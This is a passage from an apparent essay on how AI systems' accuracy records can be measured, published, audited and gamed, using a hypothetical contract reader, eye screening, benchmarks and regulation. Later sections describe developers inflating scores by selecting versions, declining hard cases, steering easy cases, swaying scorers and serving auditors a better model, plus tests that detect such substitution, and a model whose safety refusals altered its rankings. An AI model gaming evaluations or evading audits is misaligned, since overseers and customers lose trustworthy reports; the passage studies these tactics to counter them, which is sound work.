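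(18 + 135 + 42) / (20 + 150 + 50) = 195 / 220 ≈ 89%.

Without the old record, it would be 60/70, or about 86%. The discount therefore matters, and the clinic needs a reason for choosing a half.

The reason should be how much accuracy usually changes between versions. Let t be the typical size of that change, which may be in either direction. A record of n old cases, with accuracy p, is then worth about

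n / (1 + nt² / (p(1 − p)))

new ones. For 300 old cases at 90%, a half is right if accuracy typically changes by about 1.7 points. If it changes by 5 points, the 300 cases are worth only 32. In that situation even a million old cases would be worth no more than 36, because the main uncertainty is about what the developer changed. A flat discount of a half is therefore much too generous to a long record.

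One recent study suggests that changes can be larger than 1.7 points. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested AI judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They changed only the model version, keeping the instructions fixed, and compared the grades with human ones. Newer versions were not consistently better. In one test, the share of grades that matched the human ones changed by a median of 3.3 points from one Gemini or GPT version to the next. These judges matched the human grade only about half the time, so a system that is right in 90% of cases may change less.

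Individual answers can change much more than the average does. GPT-4o Mini was right and GPT-5 Mini was wrong on 28.0% of the passages. (Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but the score fell by more than 20 points from the older model to the newer one, which is possible only if the 28.0% is a share of all the passages.) GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The figure was only 2.3% between two minor releases, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. A user might therefore discount the earlier record less after a minor update than after a major one.

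The loss also depends on the instructions. When Yu and colleagues had the judges work through a list of questions about each passage, the loss between the two GPT models fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, but the loss between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%. So a discount that suits one deployer may not suit another that uses the same models with different instructions.

Updates can also make a model fail questions it used to get right, even as it improves overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. In the five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. But on a set of 164 programming problems, each update also turned 10 to 17 right answers into wrong ones. In a set of general questions, one model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest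 animal on Earth, but the updated version named the howler monkey.

If users could tell in advance which answers an update would break, they could check those and rely on the rest. Sheng and Lu tried to predict broken answers from signs such as the new model's confidence, and found that no sign worked best everywhere. In one set of multiple-choice questions, among those the old version was known to have answered correctly, the new model was less confident in a broken answer than in an unbroken one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across all the questions, as a user would meet them, the figure was only 59% to 63%. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old version. Of the three examples they describe in detail, only one produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points.

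A clinic that has kept its old cases can replace these guesses with a measurement, as long as the developer didn't train the new version on those cases. The clinic already knows the outcomes, so it can run the 300 photographs through the new version and have 300 scored cases in an afternoon, with no need for a discount. If it can rerun only some of them, it can check whether the new version makes the same mistakes as the old one. The more the two versions' errors overlap, the less the old record needs discounting. Rerunning doesn't work for tasks like negotiating a contract, because the other side would have responded differently to a different offer.

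### Running the new version beside the old

Deployers can also start a new version's record before anyone relies on it. The clinic keeps acting on the old version's answers while the new one processes the same patients' cases in the background. OpenAI similarly advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs before switching, and it promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Anthropic also recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date, and promises at least 60 days' notice.

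Running two versions on the same patients lets the clinic limit how much their accuracy could differ before it knows any outcomes. If the only possible answers are "disease" and "no disease", two versions that agree are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If they disagree about eight of the first week's 200 patients, their accuracy on those 200 differs by at most 4 percentage points. The clinic could learn this within a week, while outcomes take four weeks to arrive and for most patients never do.

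The clinic could then ask a specialist to examine only the patients on whom the versions disagree. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the versions are right 95% and 97% of the time, and that they disagree in 4% of cases, with the better one right in three-quarters of those. The clinic would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with about 780 patients, whom it would see in less than four weeks, and the specialist would have to examine only about 31 of them. Testing the versions on separate patients would take 3,000 confirmed outcomes, or more than a year at 50 a week.

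The comparison measures only the gap between the versions, so the clinic has to add that gap to the old version's known accuracy. If a year of outcomes shows that the old version is right 95% of the time, and the new one does 2 points better, the clinic can put the new version's accuracy at 97%, give or take about 1.6 points. It would know this before acting on any of the new version's answers, and within Anthropic's 60 days' notice. This largely answers the objection for a clinic that already has a good record and yes-or-no answers to compare. A clinic buying its first system has no such record, so it would have to start from reputation.

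Silent running works less well for agents. Once two versions of a purchasing agent have chosen different suppliers, they face different situations, so the company can compare only their first decisions. Silent running is also unlikely to detect rare harms. If two versions agree on all of 780 cases, the 3/n rule shows only that they disagree less than about 0.4% of the time. If, once in every 10,000 cases, the new version caused a disaster that its predecessor would have avoided, the comparison would probably not reveal it.

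## What publishing a track record during deployment would require

An eye clinic that has scored a program on its own cases for a year knows roughly how far to trust it. The next clinic to buy the program has to rely on the developer's reputation unless someone publishes the first clinic's record. Publishing it is hard mainly because nobody has all the information. The developer decides which version is running and knows when it changes. The clinic, as deployer, has the cases and learns how some of them turned out. A doctor reading a result usually doesn't know which version produced it or how often that version has been wrong.

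The developer and deployer can combine what they know if the developer attaches a version number to every answer and the deployer reports the outcome under that number. Deployers may be reluctant to do this because matching outcomes to answers takes staff time, and a patient could use a file of known errors in a lawsuit. A developer could address the first problem by charging less to customers who report outcomes. The second may require a law that keeps such files out of court, as American law already does for some hospital reviews of medical errors.

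Contracts are a simpler example than eyes because lawyers can work out the right answer without waiting to see what happens. A hypothetical program called ClauseReader tells companies whether a supplier's contract will renew automatically unless they cancel it. It answers yes or no, or refers the contract to a lawyer.

### Domain and version

A published record has to state which task it covers, because buyers may otherwise assume it covers theirs. Workado, an American firm, sold a program for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the program was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising in the United States, alleged that the underlying model's training had suited it only to academic writing. The National Law Review reports that independent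 testing had found it 53% accurate on general content, barely better than chance.

The program may have done much better on academic essays. If so, an accurate figure for essays alone would have been useful to a university and would have discouraged everyone else from relying on the program. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the case and file a compliance report every year for four years. But it can comply without giving any accuracy figures, so the order can remove a bad figure without replacing it with a good one.

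Dividing a domain finely makes a record more relevant but leaves fewer cases in each part. If the developer of ClauseReader scores 600 contracts and finds an error rate near 10%, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. If it divides the same contracts equally among 20 industries, each industry's figure has a margin of about 11 points. The developer would do better to divide them by a feature that affects difficulty and that a customer can see in advance, such as whether the parties have amended the supplier's standard wording.

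The deployer is partly responsible for the version, because a company that adds its own instructions to ClauseReader is running a new version even if the developer has changed nothing. The label on each answer therefore has to identify the deployer's instructions and settings as well as the developer's model. A name like OpenAI's "chat-latest" can't serve as a label because it has pointed to several models in turn.

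### Counting every use

Calculating an error rate takes a count of uses as well as a count of errors, and the newest American AI laws require only something like a count of errors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These duties may well help prevent disasters, but they don't produce error rates. Three reported incidents in a year could mean one in every thousand uses or one in every billion.

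The FDA has the same difficulty with medical devices. It collects reports of injuries and malfunctions but warns that the reports alone can't establish the rate of these incidents, because many go unreported and the reports don't include how often people used the device.

Waymo, by contrast, publishes the miles its taxis have driven along with their crashes. Its taxis have had roughly 185 crashes with injuries in 271 million miles, or 0.68 per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers at about 3.8. The company breaks its results down by city and by severity. It also has to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check the crash count more easily than the miles or the estimate for human drivers.

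Miles are easy to define, but a track record for a program like ClauseReader requires rules about what counts as a use. Suppose customers submit 1,000 contracts, and the program gives an answer for 800 of them, 760 correctly. Then 95% of its answers are correct, but only 76% of the contracts get a correct answer. Customers need the first figure to decide whether to believe an answer and the second to decide how many lawyers to keep. The log must therefore include the contracts for which the program declined to give an answer.

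The log must also record the program's answer before anyone corrects it. If a lawyer overrules a wrong answer and the log keeps only the final decision, the program gets credit for the lawyer's correction. But people often overrule systems that are more accurate than they are, so the lawyer's disagreement doesn't prove that the program was wrong, and someone else has to score both answers.

### Deciding what counts as right

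The second enforcement case was about what an accuracy figure meant. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm, sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. Healthcare Dive reports that the firm advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one in 100,000, which is the same rate. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the figures "likely inaccurate" in a press release. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

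Establishing such a rate would take a great deal of work. If it means severe errors per summary, the 3/n rule requires 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced over 5.4 million summaries, but someone would have to check 300,000 of them. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of one person's full-time work. If the rate was per sentence, and a summary has 20 sentences, the same figure would allow a severe error in one of every 5,000 summaries. A hospital would also need to know what Pieces counted as severe.

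Under the five-year agreement, Pieces must either define any such measure it advertises and explain how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). A buyer needs both. Even if an auditor supported the figure "less than one in 100,000", a hospital without the definition would not know what had been counted.

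For ClauseReader, two lawyers could read each contract independently and a third could settle their disagreements. None of them should see the program's answer first, because they might defer to it, and the record would then partly measure their deference. The developer should also publish how often the first two disagreed. If the lawyers' final answers are wrong at random in 3% of cases, even a perfect program will appear only 97% accurate. The developer should also explain that "right" means matching the lawyers' final answer, which may differ from what a court would decide.

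A single accuracy figure also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a renewal that ClauseReader misses costs a customer $10,000, while a false alarm costs only the $300 that a lawyer charges to look. If one program misses 40 renewals and raises ten false alarms, its mistakes cost customers $403,000. If another misses ten renewals and raises 40 false alarms, the cost is $112,000. Both programs make 50 mistakes, so they are equally accurate if they read the same number of contracts. The record therefore has to count each kind of mistake separately.

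### Choosing which cases to score

Scoring every case would be too expensive for most deployers, so they should score a random sample from the log. Scoring only the contracts that customers complained about would leave out every mistake that nobody noticed. An eye clinic could offer specialist examinations to a random sample of patients with negative results. If 300 came and 1.5% had the disease, the clinic would find four or five patients whom the program had missed.

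A simple random sample will contain few cases of any rare, difficult kind. The usual remedy is to sample those cases more heavily and then correct for it. Suppose ClauseReader answers questions about 15,000 contracts in standard wording and 3,000 amended ones, and lawyers score 600 of each. They find 12 errors in the first group and 48 in the second, which is 2% and 8%. The error rate in actual use is then

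(15,000 / 18,000) × 2% + (3,000 / 18,000) × 8% = 3%.

Simply adding up the errors would give 60 out of 1,200, or 5%, which overstates the program's error rate. A developer that scored mostly standard contracts and skipped the correction would understate it.

### Checking the record from outside

An outsider who checks only the developer's arithmetic verifies very little. She should first compare the log with records the developer has no wish to understate, such as its customer bills, and then draw the random sample herself. She also needs a copy of the counting rules from before the period began, and her own lawyers to reread some of the scored contracts.

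She doesn't need to see how the model works or what its developer trained it on, so her job is less intrusive than a safety audit of an AI company. Cotra's objection to such audits also doesn't apply to her job, because lawyers usually agree on whether a contract renews automatically.

### Showing the figure to the person who decides

A record helps more if the user sees it along with the answer. People tend to make only partial use of a stated accuracy rate, so the figure should at least be the one that applies to the answer in front of them. That is rarely the program's overall accuracy. A doctor with a negative result from IDx-DR wants to know how often negative results are wrong, which depends on how common the disease is among her patients. If p is the share of patients who have it, the share of negative results that are wrong is

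p(1 − sensitivity) / [p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity].

With the trial's sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7%, about 1.5% of negative results would be wrong at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and about 4.5% where 25% do. The maker can supply the sensitivity and specificity, but only the clinic can estimate what share of its patients have the disease.

When ClauseReader answers "no" on an amended contract, the screen could show a short note next to the answer stating that lawyers had checked 400 such answers and found 16 wrong. The note could link to the full disclosure, which would explain how the lawyers had counted.

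### A specimen disclosure

The disclosure below is a specimen. ClauseReader doesn't exist, and every figure is invented.

| Line in the disclosure | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| **Version:** ClauseReader 3.1 with standard instructions. Version 3.2 replaced it on September 14, 2026. | The figures are direct evidence only about 3.1. A customer who uses 3.2, or has added her own instructions, should discount them. |
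| **Task:** Whether a supplier's contract renews automatically. Contracts in English from 12 customers, June to August 2026. | Nothing follows about other clauses or languages. Twelve customers may not resemble the reader's company. |
| **Uses:** 20,000 contracts submitted, 18,000 answered and 2,000 referred to a lawyer. Of 4,500 amended contracts, the program referred 1,500. | One contract in ten still needs a lawyer, and one in three amended contracts does. The error rates below don't cover these. |
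| **Ground truth:** Two lawyers read each of 1,200 contracts without seeing the program's answer. A third settled 36 disagreements. | "Right" means what lawyers decided. They first disagreed on 3% of contracts, so a small gap between two programs may come from the scoring. |
| **Errors overall, weighted to actual use:** 3.0%, with a 95% interval of 2.0% to 4.0%. | About 540 of the 18,000 answers were probably wrong. |
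| **Errors by type:** Standard wording, 12 of 600. Amended contracts, 48 of 600. | The program goes wrong about four times as often on amended contracts. A company with many of them should expect more than 3% errors. |
| **Wrong "no" answers (missed renewals):** Standard wording, 4 of 400. Amended contracts, 16 of 400. | If a missed renewal costs $10,000 and a lawyer's check costs $300, it pays to check a "no" on an amended contract but not on a standard one. |
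| **Wrong "yes" answers (false alarms):** Standard wording, 8 of 200. Amended contracts, 32 of 200. | On an amended contract, about one "yes" in six is wrong. |
| **Errors costing more than $100,000:** None found. | The rate could still be as high as 0.5% for either type of contract, since lawyers scored only 600 of each. |
| **Human overrides:** Users rejected 60 of the 1,200 scored answers. The program had been right in 24 of those. | Users caught 36 of the program's 60 errors but made 24 new ones. |
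| **Baseline:** A search for words such as "renew" would have been wrong on 12% of the contracts, weighted in the same way. | The program makes a quarter as many errors as a crude method. |
| **Outside check:** An accounting firm hired by an association of customers drew the sample and matched the log to invoices. | The reader doesn't have to trust the developer's count, but she does have to trust the firm. |

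The breakdown by contract type matters most for deciding whether to check an answer. Only about 1.5% of all ClauseReader's "no" answers were wrong, which is below the 3% at which a $300 check starts to be worth the money. A customer who had only that overall rate would never check, even though a check is worth the money on average for amended contracts, where 4% of "no" answers were wrong. The 4% is uncertain, with an interval of about 2% to 6%, but it is her best estimate and she has to decide either way.

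Customers may like the line on overrides least, because it shows that users' checking helped much less than they might have supposed. After users corrected the program, 48 of the 1,200 decisions were wrong, whereas 60 would have been wrong if they had accepted every answer.

### Cost, privacy and commercial secrecy

Scoring such a record would cost about $731,000 if each of the 2,400 first readings and the 36 readings by the third lawyer costs $300. Whether that is worth paying depends on what customers would have done without the record. Suppose they would have had a lawyer check all 12,000 "no" answers, at a cost of $3.6 million. With the record, they check only the 2,000 on amended contracts, for $600,000, and lose $1 million to missed renewals on the standard contracts. They save $2 million, more than twice the cost of the scoring.

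But if they would have checked nothing and lost $1.8 million to missed renewals, the record saves them only $200,000, far less than it costs. It would pay for itself only if they kept using the same version for about a year, or if the lawyers scored a much smaller sample. So a law that required a full record for every use of AI would waste a lot of money. The case for a full record is strongest where mistakes are expensive and many customers can share the cost, or where people are now paying for checks they don't need.

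Privacy is a more serious problem for medical records than for contracts, but the solution is similar. The deployer can keep the documents, have them scored on its own premises under the auditor's supervision, and release only the counts. It should merge very small groups, since a line reporting one error in one contract might reveal whose contract it was. Outcomes that take months to appear are harder to handle, because the deployer has to keep records it might otherwise have deleted. It could keep only a random sample and ask the people concerned for permission. If many refuse, the sample may no longer be representative, so the disclosure should include the number of refusals.

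Developers can object that a published record would show rivals how many customers they have and where their products are weak. The objection has some merit, since a record would be worthless without the number of uses. But Waymo publishes its mileage in a competitive industry, and rivals can learn little from an error rate about how to build a better model. The case against publishing is stronger for a program that detects fraud, because criminals could use a detailed breakdown to find the cases it misses. The developer could publish only the totals and give the breakdown to regulators and large customers.

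The larger commercial problem is that the first firm to publish looks bad. If ClauseReader accurately reports a 3% error rate and its rival reports nothing, a customer may assume that the rival makes fewer mistakes. The Texas agreement creates this imbalance because it binds Pieces and none of its competitors. A rule covering every company that sells for a given use would avoid the problem, as would a group of large customers that refused to buy without a published record.

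### What European and American regulators ask for

The European Union comes closest to such a rule, for systems its AI Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to give deployers instructions that include the accuracy they can expect and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to declare both the levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them, which would have answered one of the questions about Pieces.

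Article 72, in the EU AI Act's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, "throughout their lifetime", including data that deployers may provide. Providers must use the data to check whether the systems still comply with the Act and need correcting. The monitoring plan goes into the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A deployer will therefore get an accuracy figure from before the system went on sale, while the provider may hold a better one from actual use. None of the three articles requires providers to give the number of cases behind a figure or to have an outsider do the counting, although outside bodies assess some high-risk systems before sale.

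In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay these duties, which were due to start applying that August. According to the law firm Cooley, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

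The amendment also changed Article 72. The European Commission was supposed to adopt binding rules with a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. If providers are free to depart from that guidance, they may count in different ways, and customers may find it hard to compare providers. A program like ClauseReader would probably not be high-risk, so its developer would have none of these duties.

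American medical regulation is at an earlier stage. In September 2025, the FDA published *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, a request for public comment on which measures and data sources work best once a device is in use, how to notice when its performance drifts, and what should trigger a response. Those are the right questions for a device like IDx-DR, whose missed cases nobody routinely looks for. But the request, open until December 1, 2025, set no requirements, so no maker had to publish an error rate because of it.

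### Measuring without the developer's help

Outsiders can measure some systems without waiting for developers or the law, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact does with chatbots. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and found that they repeated misinformation before and after the charity published its own articles on the subject. It then began asking leading models the same questions every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish the results in full, so that people can base their trust on evidence instead of marketing.

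The first report, due in mid-October 2026, covers ten weeks. Full Fact staff scored chatbots' answers by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, using 22 questions on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They checked whether the answers were correct, up to date, balanced and consistent from day to day, and whether the chatbots gave sources and admitted uncertainty. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented old information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

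Full Fact needs no permission to do this, because anyone can question a public chatbot. It publishes the questions and its own reference answers, so readers can dispute the scoring. Asking daily can also reveal that a model has changed while keeping the same name, which a one-day test would miss.

Repetition adds much less to what is known about accuracy in general. Over ten weeks, 22 questions a day come to 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but a chatbot that gets a question wrong on Monday will usually get it wrong on Tuesday. If the correlation between repeated answers to a question is 0.9, the formula for related cases gives

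1,540 / (1 + 69 × 0.9) ≈ 24

independent answers. A user could fairly conclude that a chatbot is inconsistent, or that it confuses the rules in Scotland with those in England, but not that it is right 90% of the time.

Because Full Fact chooses the questions, the benchmark also doesn't show what people actually ask, what documents they upload, or whether they believe the answers and act on them. And Full Fact can't test the many systems that the public can't access. A hospital's record summariser, for example, works on patients' files inside the hospital's network, and only the staff who treat the patient can find out whether a summary was wrong.

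## How a published record can be gamed, and what limits it

Once customers choose AI systems by their published error rates, a developer can gain by lowering its rate without improving its system. The developer seldom has to falsify anything, because it can influence which versions, cases and customers the record covers. Fund managers and heart surgeons have had the same incentive for decades, and researchers have measured how some of them responded.

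### Publishing the best of many versions

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of ClauseReader, each of which would get 80% of all contracts right, and tests each on 400 contracts. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2 percentage points.

If the scores are independent, the best of the 20 will average 83.7%, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. The developer can publish that score and let an auditor confirm every count, but its customers will still get a system that is right 80% of the time.

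This is the winner's curse that Xu and colleagues measured on public leaderboards, but a developer testing in private can control its size. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Developers could test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different labels. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between.

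Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. The site's operators replied in *Our Response* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, and that any developer could test privately. They estimate that testing 50 versions raises the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. On the Arena's scale, a model 11 points ahead should win just under 52% of votes, which is a small advantage, but that gain can still lift a model past several rivals when scores are as close as they were in the experiment.

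Investment companies do something similar when they incubate funds. A company starts several funds privately, then opens some of them to the public after seeing how they perform. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk and attracted more money when they opened, but their performance advantage then disappeared. Darden's *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its public performance was mediocre. However, *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) found that companies also released many funds that had done badly in incubation, often of kinds that attract a lot of money.

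The remedy is to choose the version using one set of cases and publish its score on another. If ClauseReader's developer picks its best version and then tests it on 400 new contracts, the expected score is 80% again. Evans found that the bias in fund returns disappears when researchers filter funds by age or by the date they received a ticker symbol. Arena has adopted a version of this rule. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, but a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

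A developer could still repeat the second test until it got a score it liked. To prevent that, it should register each version and each planned test with an outsider before the first case, and the outsider should publish every result. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to forbid withdrawals and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Registration won't stop a developer from running other tests on its own contracts, but those do little harm because they may help it find a better version without inflating that version's score on new cases.

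### Declining the hard cases

Suppose a system would get 850 of 1,000 cases right. Its developer makes it decline 200 of the 1,000 cases, half of which it would have got wrong. It now gives 800 answers, of which 750 are right, so the developer can report 94% accuracy instead of 85%.

The 94% is accurate for the answers customers receive, but it is misleading when used to compare systems. A rival that answers all 1,000 cases and gets 880 right will report 88%, although it has given 130 more correct answers. The fair comparison uses only cases that both systems answered, as the hurricane center's does, and also reports the share of cases each system declined.

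A developer free to choose how refusals are scored would have little reason to pick the less flattering rule, and the choice can change a model's ranking drastically. It did so for Claude Fable 5, though not because anyone was gaming the ranking. In June 2026, the model refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity for safety reasons. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer those questions instead, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions and ranked second. When the firm counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Vals AI published both sets of scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) included Opus's answers in Fable 5's overall score, which affected about 8% of tasks.

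An average over many domains can hide how much a model's score in one domain depends on help from other models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that counting tasks with such help as failures lowered the next model's overall index only from 67.87% to 66.85%. On SRE Bench, where other Claude models had helped with 195 of 262 tasks, the same change lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

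The simplest countermeasure is to publish the refusals, as ClauseReader's disclosure does. Another is to ask the system for a probability in every case and to score it by a rule that rewards honesty. Suppose ClauseReader gives a probability p that a contract renews automatically. The rule charges it (1 − p)² if the contract does renew and p² if it doesn't. If contracts like this one renew with probability q, the average charge is

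q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The developer can't change q(1 − q), so it does best by making p equal to q. If a contract is equally likely to go either way, an honest forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25, while a confident 95% receives about 0.45 on average. The system can't avoid the penalty for hard cases by declining them, because admitting complete uncertainty also receives 0.25.

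Some testers use a cruder rule of this kind. In Latent Space's interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the firm's founders discuss a score that penalises wrong answers but not "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Neither rule helps if customers never submit their hard cases to the system.

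### Attracting the easy cases

A developer can influence which cases its system receives. It could advertise ClauseReader to companies that use standard contracts, or charge so much for long contracts that customers send them to a lawyer instead. The table shows how this can reverse a comparison between two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy cases | 95% | 97% |
| Accuracy on hard cases | 70% | 75% |
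| Share of its cases that are easy | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy it reports | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy if 70% of cases were easy | 87.5% | 90.4% |

B is better on both kinds of case but reports the lower figure. Applying the same mix to both systems puts them in the right order. With 70% easy cases, for example, B's accuracy is

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 75% = 90.4%.

A customer should weight the developer's results by the mix of easy and hard cases she expects to have, which she can do only if the developer publishes separate figures for each.

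Heart surgery shows how this correction can fail. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass operations in 1990 and surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. After these report cards appeared, more heart attack patients had bypass operations, but the whole increase was among the less ill. Sicker patients did worse, and the share who were back in hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

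Both states already adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but only using what was in the database. A surgeon could see more, such as how severe a patient's diabetes was. Surgeons also had reason to avoid risky patients even if the adjustment was right on average, because each did so few operations that a couple of unlucky deaths could put them at the bottom of the ranking. An AI developer could similarly exploit information missing from its record by seeking out the simplest contracts among those classed as hard.

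The published record didn't show the harm, because death rates fell among patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues found the harm by following everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack, a group that surgeons couldn't select. A hospital that uses an AI system could likewise track all the patients it might have sent to the system, including those it didn't send.

Steering cases can sometimes be useful. Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards also led more of the sickest heart attack patients to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them, but concluded that the overall effect on patients was harmful, at least in the short run. A company may likewise have good reason to send easy contracts to a cheap program and hard ones to a lawyer. When comparing two programs, it can avoid the problem of case mix, as surgeons can't, by giving both the same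 random sample of contracts.

### Influencing who decides what was right

In the specimen disclosure, two lawyers read each of 1,200 contracts, and a third settled the 36 on which they disagreed. Measured against their answers, ClauseReader made 60 errors. Suppose 18 of those were on disputed contracts. If the developer paid the third lawyer and she always sided with the program, the number of errors would drop to 42 and the error rate would drop from 5% to 3.5%. Each of her decisions would still be defensible, because she would rule only on contracts that the first two lawyers had read differently.

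Because the disclosure gives the number of disputes, a reader can calculate the highest possible error rate. If the program was wrong on all 36 disputed contracts as well as the 42 where its error is undisputed, it made 78 errors, a rate of 6.5%. The auditor can narrow the range of 42 to 78 errors by having her own lawyers reread the disputed contracts.

A developer can also adapt its system to the tastes of whoever does the scoring. In April 2025, the Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a customised version optimised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Arena's voters decide which answer is better, so a model can rise by pleasing them without being right more often.

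To test how far a model can learn a scorer's preferences, Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from the Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a related benchmark marked by an AI judge. As the Arena's share of the training data rose from 0 to 70%, their win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they improved little on other tasks. The Arena's operators object that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena. The result is still a reason to be wary of scoring a track record with the same AI judge every time. Changing judges without notice would help, and so would using actual outcomes, where they exist, instead of opinions.

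Financial conflicts of interest are harder to limit. The founders of Artificial Analysis say that nobody pays to appear in its public rankings, but the firm also sells private testing to AI companies. In November 2026 it launched a benchmark jointly with Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks. There is no sign that these ties have affected its scores, but a group of AI buyers could remove the conflict by paying for the scoring themselves.

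### Giving the auditor a better system

A company that knows who its auditor is can treat that auditor differently from everyone else. Meta found out which keywords Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up, according to a 2025 Reuters report recounted in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). The regulators therefore saw fewer scams than they would have otherwise.

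An AI provider could give its auditor a model that is right 95% of the time and its customers one that is right 85% of the time. The auditor could detect this by buying answers anonymously, as an ordinary customer. If she scores 200 of them, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a ten-point gap is unmistakable. Artificial Analysis has a similar "mystery shopper" policy, and tells AI companies that it will register accounts they can't identify and run its tests through them. Its founders say that no company has objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals aren't cheating.

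A provider that gives customers the worse model only 10% of the time is much harder to catch. Average accuracy falls by one point, to 94%, and the auditor would need to score about 4,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the substitution. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of it in the text itself, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that programs trained to recognise a model's style could not tell original models from compressed, cheaper versions; their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

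*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive test. The auditor runs her own copy of the model that the provider claims to use and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers would be coming from that model. An honest provider's settings may make all the answers more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services less than 7% of the time.

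The test never caught the 10% substitution in one of the other settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The test also requires a copy of the model, so it can't check the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which only the developers and their partners can run. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that could certify which model produced an answer, but providers would have to agree to install it.

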